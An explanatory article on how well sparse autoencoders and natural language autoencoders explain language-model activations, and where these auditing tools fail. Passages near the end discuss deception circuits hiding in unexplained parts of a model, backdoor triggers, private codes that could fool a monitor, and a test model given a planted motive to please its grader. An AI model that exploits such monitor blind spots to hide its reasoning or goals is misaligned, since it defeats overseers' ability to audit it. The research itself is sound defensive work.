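In many language models, a few dimensions of the residual stream take enormous values, called massive activations, on a small number of tokens, often the first one in the text. Early MLP layers write these values, which cause attention heads to concentrate on the tokens that carry them. Delisle and Tan (2026), in *Massive Activations Confound Sparse Autoencoders*, found that massive activations can put up to 99.9% of a layer's variance along the first principal component, the direction in which the activations vary most.

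Their SAEs for Alibaba's Qwen-2.5-7B explained 99.96% of the variance. Outside the dominant direction, the same SAEs left 33% unexplained. To see how both figures can be true, let w be the share of the variance that lies along the dominant direction. The total unexplained fraction U is then a weighted average:

U = w · U₁ + (1 − w) · U₂

where U₁ is the fraction unexplained along the dominant direction and U₂ is the fraction unexplained everywhere else. The SAEs rebuilt the dominant direction almost exactly, so U₁ is close to zero and

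0.0004 ≈ (1 − w) × 0.33

This makes 1 − w about 0.0012, so the dominant direction must hold about 99.88% of the variance. Delisle and Tan measured 99.888%. With unrounded figures, the error outside that direction is about 890 times as large as the headline figure suggests.

The same calculation can reverse a comparison between models. These are Delisle and Tan's measurements for four of the models they tested:

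| Model | Variance along the dominant direction | Variance explained | Unexplained outside that direction |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen-2.5-7B | 99.9% | 99.96% | 33.0% |
| GPT-2 | 96.9% | 99.6% | 14.1% |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 96.7% | 99.2% | 25.5% |
| Gemma-2-9B | 69.3% | 93.3% | 21.7% |

The Gemma SAEs had the lowest variance explained of the four, but they did better than the Qwen and Llama SAEs outside the dominant direction.

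Delisle and Tan call their correction a bypass. They centre the activations on their average, find the dominant direction v, and subtract each activation's component along it, (v · x)v. They train the SAE on the remainder, then add the component to the SAE's reconstruction before putting it back into the network. For Qwen, this reduced the unexplained fraction outside the dominant direction from 33.0% to 21.8%. For the other models, it reduced the error by only 0.8% to 4.9% of its previous value. The SAE doesn't explain the bypassed component, which is one number per token, but the network uses it, so an auditor still has to account for it.

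An auditor can score an existing SAE more fairly, without retraining it, by computing variance explained only on the part of the activation outside the dominant direction v. This makes little difference for Gemma Scope and Llama Scope, where the unexplained fraction outside v is typically only 2–5% larger than the total unexplained fraction, so the results of Engels and colleagues largely hold. The unexplained fraction outside v is typically about twice the total for the newer Gemma Scope 2 and nearly 99 times the total for Qwen Scope, a public collection of SAEs for Alibaba's models. The Qwen Scope ratio fell to about 1.03 when Delisle and Tan left out the 0.8% of activations with the most extreme lengths, as its developers had done in training.

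### Variance is not importance

Even with the dominant direction removed, variance explained weights each remaining direction by its variance. How well variance measures a direction's importance depends on what the network does with that direction. *Representation biases* (Lampinen, Chan and colleagues, 2025) discusses a small network where variance is clearly a poor measure of importance. The original experiments are in *Learned feature representations are biased by complexity, learning order, position, and more* (Lampinen, Chan and Hermann, 2024).

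The network learned to answer two yes-or-no questions about a list of binary inputs: an easy one whose answer was a linear function of the inputs, and a hard one whose answer was highly nonlinear. It answered both perfectly on examples outside its training data. In the layer just before the output, the easy answer accounted for over 50% of the variance and the hard one for only about 5%. An SAE that lost only the hard answer could therefore reconstruct about 95% of the variance, but a network using that reconstruction would do no better than chance on the hard question.

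Part of the reason is that networks tend to learn easy features first, and features learned first take up more of the variance. Training the network on the hard question first narrowed the gap. A nonlinear feature can also have several non-equivalent representations, which spreads its variance over more dimensions. *Learned feature representations are biased by complexity, learning order, position, and more* reports similar biases from a feature's frequency in the training data and its position in the output. If someone added a mechanism late in training and it rarely activates, it could have several of the properties associated with low variance.

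There is some evidence of the same thing in large models. *Feature Superposition in Neural Networks* describes an experiment by Gurnee and colleagues, who separated a small component from a model's internal representation of a concept. The component was built from directions to which the model's choice of words is especially sensitive, and it held about 6–7% of the variance. When they swapped it for the matching component of a second concept, the second concept appeared among the model's top five answers on 59% of trials, compared with 5% when they swapped the rest of the representation. The survey identified no replication of this result, and the models are proprietary.

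A high-variance direction can also have very little effect on the output. In another experiment in the survey, Braun and colleagues found that the highest-variance direction at one point in a network had no effect on the output after the first token, yet an ordinary SAE had assigned 593 features to it.

Ignoring variance altogether wouldn't help. Lampinen and colleagues point out that their small network has only two outputs, so at most two directions in its last layer can affect its behaviour, and the rest are noise for this purpose. A score that counted every direction equally would mostly measure how well the SAE copied that noise.

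Intervening on features gives better evidence of importance, but Lampinen and colleagues note that researchers usually choose what to intervene on with tools that favour high-variance directions. Researchers may therefore confirm that every feature they found matters and still miss others. A strong intervention on one feature can also hide the contribution of a second mechanism, which makes the first look like the only one.

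Lampinen and colleagues' most extreme case is homomorphic encryption, a way of computing on encrypted data without decrypting it. In a simple version that handles only addition, we can hide 3 and 4 by adding the secret random numbers 58 and 71 and keeping only the last two digits of any result. This gives 61 and 75, which add up to 136, shortened to 36. Anyone who knows the secret numbers can add them to get 129, shorten that to 29, and subtract it from 36 to get 7. Someone who sees only 61, 75 and 36 learns nothing about the original numbers or their sum. Full schemes also handle multiplication, and therefore any calculation built from addition and multiplication.

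A network that worked like this could use a piece of information at every step even though its activations contained no readable feature for an SAE to find. Homomorphic encryption is too slow for many practical uses, and Lampinen and colleagues suggest that similar computational demands may lead trained networks to use simpler formats. The example proves that computation doesn't require readable features, but it isn't evidence that ordinary training produces encrypted ones.

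### Why a dictionary is not a census

A dictionary with a good reconstruction score may not be a fair list of what a layer represents. One way to check is to train a second SAE on the same data and compare their features. Delisle and Tan recount that Paulo and Belrose did this for Llama 3 8B in 2025 and found that only about 30% of the features matched.

In *Unstable Features, Reproducible Subspaces*, Gerasimov, Rusalev and colleagues (2026) repeated the comparison on a much larger scale. They trained 96 SAEs on the same GPT-2 activations, in the same order, and changed only the random starting values. Each SAE had 16,384 features and explained about 89% of the variance. They counted two features as the same if their directions had a cosine similarity of at least 0.7. By this measure, 52% of features recurred in at least 95% of the other runs, while about 10% (some 1,600) recurred in at most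 5%. Longer training reduced this second group at first, but its share levelled off at about 8% after 10 billion tokens. Allowing more active features per token raised the variance explained but made the features less reproducible.

The features that fail to recur seem to matter little individually. Removing them did much less damage to the reconstruction and to the model's predictions than removing a quarter as many stable ones. Together, they cover much the same region of activation space in every run, so the runs probably differ in how they divide up a shared structure. This is reassuring about whether the SAE has captured that structure, but less helpful to an auditor who needs to identify one particular feature. The unstable features activated less often than the stable ones and more often responded to surface details such as fragments of words. An auditor may need such a feature, because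 a planted mechanism could well have a rare string as its trigger.

Delisle and Tan found a more serious problem when they ranked features by how much removing each one harmed the model's predictions. In GPT-2, 47 of the top 50 features had no match in another run, compared with about 27 of a random 50. Most of the top features were fragments of the dominant direction. An SAE can build that direction in infinitely many ways from features that each point partly along it, as long as their other components cancel. Removing one fragment upsets the cancellation, which makes the fragment look important.

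With the bypass, 73–99.5% of the top 50 features matched between runs in the affected models, up from 4–39.5%, but the rate across whole dictionaries stayed between 44% and 68%. These findings are compatible with those of Gerasimov and colleagues, because importance and reproducibility were weakly positively correlated over all features and the failure was mainly at the very top of the ranking.

The amount of training data also changes which features an SAE learns. *Diminishing Returns of Data in Sparse Autoencoders* (Ghosh, Mathai and colleagues, 2026) compared SAEs trained on 5 to 50 million tokens with a reference trained on 500 million. In Gemma 2 2B, the SAEs trained on less data soon preserved the model's predictions almost as well as the reference did, but their features took much longer to converge. For BatchTopK SAEs, a common type, only 2.2% of features had a strict match in the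 reference after 5 million tokens, and 28.9% did after 50 million. For the older ReLU SAEs, the figures were 28.4% and 47.3%.

Two features counted as a strict match only if they agreed closely both in the direction that activates them and in the direction they add to the reconstruction. Looser matches could be misleading. For example, one feature in an SAE trained on 5 million tokens responded to medical topics such as cancer, while its nearest counterpart in the reference responded to mathematical expressions and code.

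Ghosh and colleagues also prove that SAEs trained on different amounts of data will converge on the same features if there is enough data, training finds the best possible solution, and that solution is unique apart from the order of the features. Uniqueness is doubtful in practice. The solution is not unique when an SAE has no penalty on feature strengths, because it can then rebuild a dominant direction in many ways, or when different sets of features can describe a region of activation space equally well.

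Gerasimov and colleagues had some success making dictionaries more consistent. They pooled the features from several runs, kept those most likely to recur, and briefly trained the resulting SAE. It explained nearly as much variance as an ordinary SAE. But if every run misses a feature, the pool won't contain it and comparing runs won't reveal it.

Artificial data can reveal these omissions because the researchers know the true features. *Feature Superposition in Neural Networks* describes tests in which Korznikov and colleagues generated activations from 3,200 random directions in 100 dimensions and trained SAEs with 3,200 features on them. When all the features were equally common, two types of SAE explained about 67% of the variance but recovered only three of the directions. When some features were much more common than others, as in language, they explained 71% and recovered 7–9% of the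 directions, nearly all of them among the most frequent. The result depends heavily on the kind of SAE, since a third type recovered 99.9% in the test with equally common features. An auditor of a real network can't tell from the variance explained whether an SAE has recovered nearly all of the true features or only a few.

An SAE's dictionary can contain the right direction for a feature even though the matching entry never activates when the feature is present. Bal (2026), in *From Geometric Recovery to Causal Validation*, examined 22 known features of a toy network, all of which had a close match in the SAE's dictionary. For two of them, the matching entry never activated when the feature was present, and in a poorly trained SAE this was true of 17. One cause is that networks in superposition often give two features opposite directions. The usual matching test ignores the sign, so it can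 pair a feature with the entry for its opposite, which activates only when the other feature is present. In a published SAE for GPT-2, Bal found matches for 7 of 83 concepts, and one of the seven had the same fault, so a monitor that relied on that entry would miss the concept.

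## Running the network on the explained part alone

Researchers can compute variance explained without running any of the layers that use the activation, so they learn little from it about what the missing part does. A more direct test is to replace every activation x at a chosen layer with the SAE's copy, SAE(x), run the later layers as usual, and measure how much worse the model predicts text.

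The usual measure is cross-entropy loss, the average of −ln p over many tokens, where p is the probability the model gave to the token that actually came next. The loss is in nats, and lower is better. If a model has a loss of 2.0 on its own activations and 2.5 on the rebuilt ones, its typical probability for the right token has fallen from about 13.5% (e^−2.0) to about 8.2% (e^−2.5).

### Loss recovered and its baseline

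Researchers often turn the three losses involved into a percentage:

loss recovered = (L_removed − L_rebuilt) / (L_removed − L_original)

L_removed is the loss when researchers remove the activations altogether, usually by setting them to zero. If removal raises the loss in the example to 12, the score is (12 − 2.5)/(12 − 2.0), or 95%. If removal raises it only to 7, the score is 4.5/5.0, or 90%, even though the SAE is the same and still raises the loss from 2.0 to 2.5.

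Setting the residual stream to zero erases everything the earlier layers computed. A model that gave equal probability to each of 50,000 tokens would have a loss of ln 50,000, about 10.8, so a baseline of 12 is worse than uniform guessing. Almost any reconstruction looks good by comparison. An auditor should therefore ask for all three losses, not just the percentage.

The score also depends only on the probability given to the correct token. A rebuilt model could match the original on that probability, give different probabilities to all the other tokens, and still score 100%. Many studies therefore also report the KL divergence between the two sets of predictions, which takes every token into account.

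### Damage as lost training compute

In *Scaling and Evaluating Sparse Autoencoders* (2025, first released in 2024), Gao, Dupré la Tour and colleagues at OpenAI suggested that a more natural scale is the compute needed to train a model that predicts equally badly. Their largest SAE, with 16 million features, scored 98.2% on loss recovered when they replaced GPT-4's activations with the SAE's reconstructions, using zeros as the baseline. But GPT-4 then predicted text only as well as a model trained with 10% of GPT-4's compute.

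The two figures for the same SAE differ so much because loss falls slowly as training compute grows. Even a small rise in loss can therefore be equivalent to removing most of the training compute.

GPT-4 is now an old model, and the newest figures are for smaller, open ones. Delisle and Tan measured the damage in nats, with and without their bypass for the dominant direction:

| Model | Original loss | Increase with a standard SAE | Increase with the bypass |
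|---|---|---|---|
| Pythia-1.4B | 3.190 | 0.108 | 0.097 |
| Pythia-6.9B | 2.967 | 0.238 | 0.213 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 2.725 | 0.089 | 0.086 |
| Qwen-2.5-7B | 2.510 | 0.115 | 0.065 |
| Gemma-2-2B | 3.107 | 0.089 | 0.084 |
| Gemma-2-9B | 2.884 | 0.080 | 0.078 |

The loss increases in the Pythia rows can be roughly converted into training compute. Pythia models of every size were trained on the same amount of text, so their training compute is roughly proportional to their size. With a standard SAE in place, Pythia-6.9B has a loss of 2.967 + 0.238 = 3.205, slightly worse than the 3.190 of the unmodified Pythia-1.4B. By this measure, inserting the SAE is equivalent to losing about 80% of the larger model's training compute.

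The Gemma SAE does less harm. Its increase of 0.080 is a little over a third of the gap between the 9-billion-parameter model and the 2-billion one. That is still a large drop in performance if the auditor wants to substitute the explained part for the model.

### Whether the errors do unusual harm

The damage might be this large because SAEs tend to lose exactly what the network needs, or because any error of the same size would do as much damage. In March 2024 Wes Gurnee tried to distinguish these explanations in GPT-2 small by comparing the SAE's reconstruction of each activation with a random point at the same distance from the original. Substituting the reconstruction changed the model's predictions 2.2 to 4.5 times as much as substituting the random point, depending on the layer, and shrinkage did not explain the difference. Gurnee called the errors pathological, and Engels and colleagues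 cited the result when they split the error into linear and nonlinear parts.

If Gurnee was right, reducing the reconstruction error might do little to make SAEs more faithful. But the comparison depends on how the random error is chosen. Activations in GPT-2 small have 768 dimensions and vary far more along some directions than others. A random error chosen without regard to this lies mostly along directions in which real activations hardly vary, and the later layers may barely respond to changes in those directions.

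In experiments on GPT-2 small, Stefan Heimersheim and Jake Mendel (2024) found that random directions of this naive kind affected the output much less than random directions with the same mean and covariance as real activations (covariance describes how much the activations vary along each direction). They also found that real activations sit on plateaus, meaning that the output hardly changes when an activation moves a short way in a random direction, then changes quickly once it moves further. One possible explanation is that a network in superposition has to suppress small amounts of interference between its features.

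*Investigating Sensitive Directions in GPT-2* (Lee and Heimersheim, 2024) corrected a flaw in an earlier baseline. That baseline moved the original activation x in the direction y − x, where y is another activation. This partly deletes x, which does more damage than adding something unrelated. The new baseline uses the difference between two other activations, either real ones or random ones with matching covariance.

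On about two million tokens, Lee and Heimersheim reproduced Gurnee's result against naive random errors. The SAE's errors no longer looked unusual when compared with the new baselines. They matched the baselines closely at layer 6, where Lee and Heimersheim did most of their work, but the match varied considerably between layers. Heimersheim later added a note to the earlier post expressing less confidence in its finding that directions towards real activations are especially sensitive.

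So there is little reason now to think that SAEs selectively lose important content. Their errors still do harm, since a random error with realistic covariance also damages the model. Lee and Heimersheim also point out that they mainly compared averages, which can hide a lot of variation. Gurnee had found that many reconstructions were about as harmful as a random error, while many others were much worse. An auditor would want to know which tokens have the much worse reconstructions.

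Another experiment suggests that a list of features, even when the features are right, leaves out something about how they combine in a real activation. *Evaluating Synthetic Activations composed of SAE Latents in GPT-2* (2024) built artificial activations out of SAE features, copying some of the statistical and geometric properties of real combinations. These affected GPT-2 more like real activations than cruder mixtures did, but they had no plateaus around them.

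### Replacing several layers

When activations are replaced at only one layer, the rest of the network still runs, including the parts nobody has explained. Running the network on the explained part alone would require replacing activations throughout the network, and the errors would compound.

Suppose each replacement adds an error of size ε, and the layers between two replacements multiply any error already present by g. If the errors all point the same way, which is the worst case, the total after n replacements is

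ε (1 + g + g² + … + gⁿ⁻¹)

With four replacements, this is 4ε if g is 1 and about 8ε if g is 1.5. The error may also grow because each SAE learned to rebuild activations from the unmodified network, and it may be less accurate once earlier replacements have altered its input.

Poduval, Yeung and colleagues (2026), in *ReSAE*, tried to reduce both effects. Much of what an ordinary SAE reconstructs at a later layer is information that was already in the residual stream at an earlier one. They therefore fitted a linear formula that predicts the later activation x₂ from the earlier activation x₁, and trained the later SAE only on what the formula missed:

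r = x₂ − (A x₁ + c)

Here A is a matrix of fitted weights and c is a fixed vector. To rebuild the later activation, they apply the formula to the rebuilt earlier activation and add the second SAE's reconstruction of r. If an error at the first layer changes the later activation in the way the formula predicts, the subtraction removes that change before the second SAE receives its input.

In Pythia-1.4B, these residualized SAEs (ReSAEs) explained 78–86% of the variance, against 82–90% for ordinary SAEs. But when Poduval and colleagues replaced all four chosen layers and gave each SAE clean activations as input, the ReSAEs preserved the model's predictions better at every setting, so an auditor choosing by variance explained would have picked the worse SAEs for this purpose. With 320 active features per token, the loss with ReSAEs was 2.398, compared with 2.260 for the unmodified model.

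The test with clean activations doesn't let errors travel between SAEs. When they do travel, the damage is far greater. Poduval and colleagues replaced four to seven of the 42 layers in Gemma-2-9B:

| Increase in loss (nats) | Ordinary SAEs | ReSAEs |
|---|---|---|
| Each SAE receives what earlier replacements produced | 1.59 to 2.37 | 0.74 to 1.09 |

For ReSAEs working from clean activations, the increase was only 0.03 to 0.06, so nearly all of the damage came from errors passing from one replacement to the next. An increase of 0.74 roughly halves the typical probability of the right token, and an increase of 2.37 cuts it to less than a tenth. These increases occurred with most of the layers still running on their own activations.

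ReSAEs don't always outperform ordinary SAEs. In Pythia, when errors could propagate, ordinary SAEs did better with few active features per SAE, and ReSAEs overtook them only at 160 or more. Ordinary SAEs were also usually better at removing an unwanted association from Pythia without harming the rest of a task.

An auditor also cannot estimate the joint damage by testing layers one at a time and adding up the results. Poduval and colleagues compared this sum with the damage from replacing all the layers together. For ordinary SAEs in Pythia, the joint damage was much smaller than the sum. One possible reason is that several SAEs lose the same information, and losing it again does no further damage. For ReSAEs with 80 or more active features, the joint damage was much closer to the sum.

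### Good scores without learned features

A good reconstruction would be less impressive if a network that had learned nothing could be reconstructed equally well. Heap, Lawson and colleagues (2025) tested this in *Automated Interpretability Metrics Do Not Distinguish Trained and Random Transformers* by training SAEs on Pythia models with randomized weights. Loss recovered is meaningless for such a model, because it predicts very poorly whether or not its activations are replaced. They could still compare trained and random models on variance explained and on how accurately written descriptions of the features predicted where those features were active.

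On both measures, the random networks were often close to the trained ones, and much closer to them than to a control that gave each word a new random vector every time it appeared. The most likely reason is that text is already sparse (any given word is usually absent) and a random network preserves some of that structure. Heap and colleagues showed with toy networks that this can happen, but did not establish whether it explains their main result.

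Defenders of SAEs replied that the comparison favored the random networks. A feature that responds to a single word is very easy to describe, so an SAE with many such features gets a high description score. The data of Heap and colleagues support this objection. In random networks, features tended to respond to one or a few tokens at every depth, while in trained networks they responded to a wider range of tokens in later layers. Heap and colleagues also say that SAEs may capture a great deal that comes from training, but that the average scores don't show it.

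Korznikov, Galichin and colleagues (2026), in *Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders*, applied a stricter version of the check. They kept the trained network, Gemma 2 2B, and restricted what the SAE could learn. In one setup, each feature's direction had to keep a cosine similarity of at least 0.8 with its random starting direction. That SAE explained 79% of the variance, compared with 85% for an unrestricted one.

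The restricted SAEs also did well in tests that intervene on the network. One such test edits the features for "Paris" so that the model's answers place the city in Japan but still give French as the language spoken there. On a scale from 0 to 1, the restricted SAEs averaged 0.73 and the unrestricted ones 0.72. When Korznikov and colleagues fixed the directions completely at random, scores fell to between 0.57 and 0.62, so learning the directions does help. But an SAE with tens of thousands of features can score well even when its directions are mostly random, so a good score is weak evidence that its features are the ones the network uses.

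### Simplified models on unfamiliar data

All of these scores also depend on the test text. In *Interpretability Illusions in the Generalization of Simplified Models*, Friedman, Lampinen and colleagues (2023) studied cases where a simplified model matches the original on familiar data but diverges on new data. They used small transformers and simpler tools than SAEs, which let them control exactly how the new data differed.

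One set of transformers learned to close brackets correctly, as in "{[]()}", with 20 types of bracket nested up to 10 deep. The second layer finds the most recent bracket still open. Friedman and colleagues simplified this step by compressing the vectors that determine where the layer attends. With only four dimensions, the simplified model matched nearly all of the original's predictions on bracket arrangements like those in training. On new arrangements, the original still got almost everything right, but the simplified model often disagreed with it.

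The compressed vectors kept coarse information, such as whether a bracket was at an odd or even depth, which was usually enough on familiar examples. They lost finer distinctions. An auditor who studied only the simplified version would have underestimated what the model could do.

A simplified network can also be more accurate than the original. In another simplification, the layer attended only to the highest-scoring bracket, and the network was slightly more accurate than the original on brackets nested more deeply than in training. An auditor relying on the simplified version would have missed some of the original's mistakes. If those mistakes are dangerous, this is more worrying than underestimating the original's accuracy.

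Friedman and colleagues found a similar gap in larger models trained to complete Java code. Simplifying one attention head that helps copy earlier words left 75% of the relevant predictions unchanged in Java, but as few as 61% in other programming languages. They found no clear gap for Java code with deeper nesting, so a simplification doesn't always do worse on unfamiliar data. Fitting the simplification to more varied data might help, but it could still lose features that are rare or weakly represented.

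### Running only what is understood

Clearing a model by inspecting a simplified copy is therefore risky. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026), a review of mechanistic interpretability, points out that the model may still have a deception circuit even if researchers find none in the copy.

One reply to Nanda's 2025 argument against relying on interpretability proposed running only the part of a model that researchers understand. If they understood 99.9% of it, they could leave out the 0.1% that might contain a deception circuit, and would not have to infer whether it did. The commenter hoped that the result would be capable enough to automate research, or to serve as a trusted overseer while people worked on the rest.

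Running the network on the explained part alone is a good idea in principle, but current explanations are far too incomplete. Another participant in the discussion knew of no explanation that accounted for more than about 20–50% of even the tiny part of a model it addressed. They cited results from causal scrubbing, which tests whether an explanation has left components out. Nanda's main concern was also whether anyone could reach 99.9%.

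It also matters what the 99.9% measures. If it is the share of loss recovered, then with an original loss of 2.0 nats and a baseline of 12, the loss would rise by only 0.01 nats. Replacing just one layer of GPT-4 gave a fairly close score of 98.2%, but lost 90% of the model's effective training compute.

Nanda's second objection, which would apply even to a nearly perfect reconstruction, is that rebuilt activations may carry information that the features' labels don't mention. Some of it could be in the exact strength of each feature, and some in features that don't mean quite what people think. Suppose 300 features are active on a token and each can take four distinguishable strengths without making its label wrong. The strengths could then carry 600 bits, whereas identifying one token out of 50,000 takes about 16. Nothing suggests that ordinary networks hide information this way, but an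 auditor who reads only the labels would not notice if one did.

Nanda was also unsure that a stricter standard of understanding would be enough, given how a network's many heuristics might combine. Nanda thought there was a more than 0.1% chance that a superintelligence could deliberately hide something in a system that people think they understand. That chance alone would rule out the 99.9% reliability Nanda had suggested as a standard.

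Gao and colleagues had already tried a version of the experiment that removes the hidden capacity. They described each feature in an SAE for GPT-2 small with short token patterns, some containing wildcards, and used these descriptions to calculate how strongly each feature should be active. They then rebuilt the activations from these strengths and ran the model on them. This blocked any information that the descriptions missed from passing through that layer.

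In the best case, GPT-2 predicted text better than a simple model that guesses the next token from the current one alone, but it lost most of the predictive ability that the SAE's own reconstruction had preserved. Token patterns are a crude way to describe a feature, as Gao and colleagues acknowledge, and richer descriptions should do better.

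## Checking explanations written in words

Ordinary English can describe an activation much more fully than token patterns can. In *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations*, Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni and colleagues (2026) trained one language model to describe an activation in a few short passages, and a second to rebuild the activation from those passages alone. They did this at Anthropic, mainly with Claude models. If the rebuilt activation is close to the original, the text must carry a lot of information about it, but this doesn't show that the text is true.

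### How a natural language autoencoder works

Both halves of a natural language autoencoder (NLA) start as copies of the model under study. The verbalizer reads a fixed prompt in which the activation takes the place of one token's starting vector, and then writes its description. The reconstructor keeps only the layers up to the one under study. It reads the description, and a fitted linear formula turns its last activation into the rebuilt one. If x is the original activation, scaled to length 1, and R(z) is what the reconstructor makes of the text z, training tries to minimise the average of

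‖x − R(z)‖²

An untrained verbalizer writes nonsense because its input has never included an activation in place of a word. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues therefore began with a warm start, in which they cut off snippets of text at random points and asked Claude Opus 4.5 what a language model must be "thinking about" at the end of each one. The verbalizer learned to produce these summaries from the activations, and the reconstructor learned to produce the activations from the summaries. Claude saw only the text, so the summaries are guesses about what the activations contain. After the warm start, an NLA typically explained 30–40% of the variance.

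The next stage is reinforcement learning, which makes outputs that earn a higher score more likely. In the open-model version, the verbalizer writes several descriptions of each activation, and training favours those with the smallest reconstruction error. The reconstructor learns from the same descriptions as the verbalizer trains. A penalty keeps the verbalizer's style close to what it was at the end of the warm start. In some early runs without a warm start, the descriptions became garbled even as the variance explained rose. The finished NLAs for three Claude models explained 60–80% of the variance.

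### What the missing part could contain

Some of the missing 20–40% may be detail that doesn't fit, since a description has fewer than 500 tokens. Some may be impossible to put into words. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues mention that a model with a backdoor may be unable to state its trigger, even when other tools can detect it. They aren't sure an NLA would find safety-relevant information that the model can't state.

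Training also fails to reward some information that a description could easily express. Lek, Xia and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding Confabulation and Rethinking Reconstruction in Activation Explanations*, show this with four equally likely activations, pointing right, left, up and down. If μ is the average of the activations that fit a description, the smallest average error that any rebuild of length 1 can achieve is

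2 − 2‖μ‖

With no description, the four directions cancel, so μ is zero and the error is 2. The description "horizontal" rules out two of the four, but right and left also cancel, so the error is still 2. The verbalizer therefore gets no extra reward for writing "horizontal", even though the word is true and informative. Lek and colleagues' alternative, Flow-NLA, also gives the reconstructor a noisy copy of the activation and rewards text that helps to remove the noise. If the noisy copy lies between right and up, the reconstructor can use "horizontal" to choose right over up.

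Improving reconstruction can even remove useful information from the text. In *Evaluating and Improving Natural Language Autoencoders*, Bazzani and Mossing (2026) trained NLAs on Qwen3-8B and tested what a reader could learn from the descriptions. The descriptions soon became better at revealing when a book was written and which technique the model might be using on a maths problem. With further training they became worse at both, although reconstruction kept improving. Bazzani and Mossing suggest that details useful to the reconstructor may displace details useful to an auditor.

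### Whether meaning carries the rebuild

The verbalizer and reconstructor could learn a private code, in which the reconstructor decodes the words in a way no human reader would guess. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues looked for one by paraphrasing the descriptions, shuffling their bullet points and translating them into French. Each change lowered the variance explained only slightly, and the drop did not grow during training, so they found little evidence of a code.

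In another test, they took a description of Claude Opus 4.6's activation from partway through a rhyming couplet, replaced "rabbit" with "mouse", and changed related words to match. They rebuilt activations from both versions of the description and added the difference to the model's own activation. The model then switched its rhyme about half the time, which is good evidence that the reconstructor responds to the meaning of at least some of the words.

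Codes do appear in other settings. Dingeto (2026), in *Train the Model, Not the Reader*, built small artificial examples in which the truth of every statement was known. In all five standard runs, the reconstruction came to depend on false wording. A separately trained reconstructor hardly responded to that wording, so an auditor can look for codes by swapping in an independent reconstructor.

Even without a code, the reconstruction depends mostly on the explanation's gist. Dingeto took 1,517 specific claims from a released NLA for Qwen2.5-7B and replaced each with a false one. Only about 2% of the replacements made the reconstruction detectably worse. The true share is probably higher, because in a control, this kind of test detected a topic known to be in the activation only 28% of the time. Masking the content words ruined the reconstruction, while paraphrasing did not.

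*On the Monitorability of Natural Language Autoencoders* (Denamganaï, 2026) examined a released NLA for the same model. In one description, a user was asking about trademark compliance, and a false version changed only "trademark" to "copyright". Making one claim false in this way increased the angle between the rebuilt and original activations by 0.06 degrees on average. A light paraphrase that kept every claim true increased it by 1.78 degrees, and a description of a different conversation increased it by 23.86 degrees.

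Denamganaï used the reconstruction to choose between descriptions. This method selected the right description over descriptions of other conversations in all 320 comparisons. It selected the right description over descriptions with one false claim 60.2% of the time, but the margin of error included 50%, the rate expected from guessing. These claims were about the conversation, so an auditor can check them by reading it. Nobody has run the same test on claims about what the model intends, because nobody knows which of those claims are true.

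A false claim about purpose could be especially likely to go undetected. Šekrst and Geld (2026), in *Natural Language Autoencoders Identify Without Explaining*, imagine a description which says that an activation responds to words like "sorry" and "unfortunately", and that the model is deciding to soften bad news. The list of words may be enough for the reconstructor to rebuild the activation, so the claim about softening bad news could be false without affecting the score.

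### How often the explanations are false

Lek and colleagues checked claims in the explanations from four released NLAs against the text the model had read. For each NLA, the text contradicted or failed to support more than 75% of the claims. They also trained new NLAs on three open models and found that unsupported claims and writing defects generally rose with variance explained. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues had found a substantial but roughly constant rate of false claims in their Claude NLAs, so the trend may depend on the model or on how researchers count such claims.

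Flow-NLA made fewer unsupported claims without losing much useful information. For Gemma 3 12B, 61% of its claims lacked support, compared with 78% for an ordinary NLA. Bazzani and Mossing also improved accuracy by rewarding true claims and penalising false ones in a short final phase of training. When they did this throughout training, the descriptions became vague.

False claims are usually related to the text. Given a passage about Korean historical records, the Opus 4.6 NLA named a historical source the passage never mentioned. Claims about the theme were more reliable than claims about details, and claims that recurred at several nearby tokens were more likely to be true. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues therefore advise auditors to read for themes and confirm anything important by another method.

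### The Carthage experiments

In July 2026, other researchers tested how much the finished descriptions depend on Claude's guesses in the warm start. They trained NLAs on Qwen2.5-7B with Anthropic's released code and 20,000 documents, a fifth of the original number. Their control explained 70% of the variance, compared with 75% for Anthropic's. In the other runs, they changed only what Claude wrote for the warm start.

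They first added the sentence "Furthermore, I think that Carthage must be destroyed" to every summary. After the warm start, the verbalizer reliably ended its descriptions with it. Reinforcement learning removed it from all the descriptions in fewer than 100 steps, about 12% of that stage. A sentence that is the same for every activation gives the reconstructor no information and uses up part of a 150-token limit.

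They next asked Claude to weave a love of Carthage into the summaries, so that it would be harder to remove. After 100 steps, 9% of descriptions still mentioned Carthage, and after 200 steps 0.6% did. At the end, two of 1,000 descriptions mentioned it. Neither expressed affection for it, and one referred to Carthage College.

The most revealing run asked Claude to make every statement in its summaries false. Claude Opus 4.8 later judged the NLAs' claims against the text, giving partial credit:

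| Summaries used in the warm start | Variance explained at the end | True claims after the warm start | True claims at the end |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude's honest guesses | 70% | 21% | 7.6% |
| Deliberately false statements | 68% | 0.08% | 0.7% |

The two NLAs reconstructed activations almost equally well, although one's explanations were right about ten times as often as the other's. Reinforcement learning very slightly improved the accuracy of the NLA that was usually wrong and greatly reduced the accuracy of the other.

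The reconstructor may rely mostly on a few true words. Even when told to write falsehoods, Claude nearly always quoted the last word of the text correctly, and an NLA whose warm start used only the final paragraph of each summary still reached 67%. False statements can also be informative if they vary with the text. If the verbalizer always mentions Portuguese fishing villages when the text is about Latin American textiles, the reconstructor can learn the connection. In a later, quicker experiment, an NLA that began by trying to quote the last 64 tokens also reached 67%, though its descriptions looked quite different.

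Training can therefore remove text that explains nothing, at least when the text is as constant as the Carthage sentence. It is much less likely to remove a false sentence that appears only with certain activations. An auditor who reads that a model "wants to please its grader" therefore can't conclude that the claim is true just because it remained after training.

These experiments used one fairly small, old model and little data. Anthropic's NLA for Opus 4.6 was more accurate, with 64% of its claims about themes and 24% of its claims about details proving true. Yet it explained only 61% of the variance, less than either NLA in the table, so we can't use variance explained to tell which NLA is more accurate.

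### What the audits found and missed

Even so, NLAs help auditors find hidden motives. Anthropic's *Natural Language Autoencoders* (2026) summarises a test on a version of Claude Haiku 3.5 with a planted motive to do whatever it believed would score well with the model that graded it in training. AI auditors with an NLA discovered the motive in 12–15% of runs, without seeing the data that had planted it. Without an NLA, they succeeded in less than 3% of runs, even with other interpretability tools.

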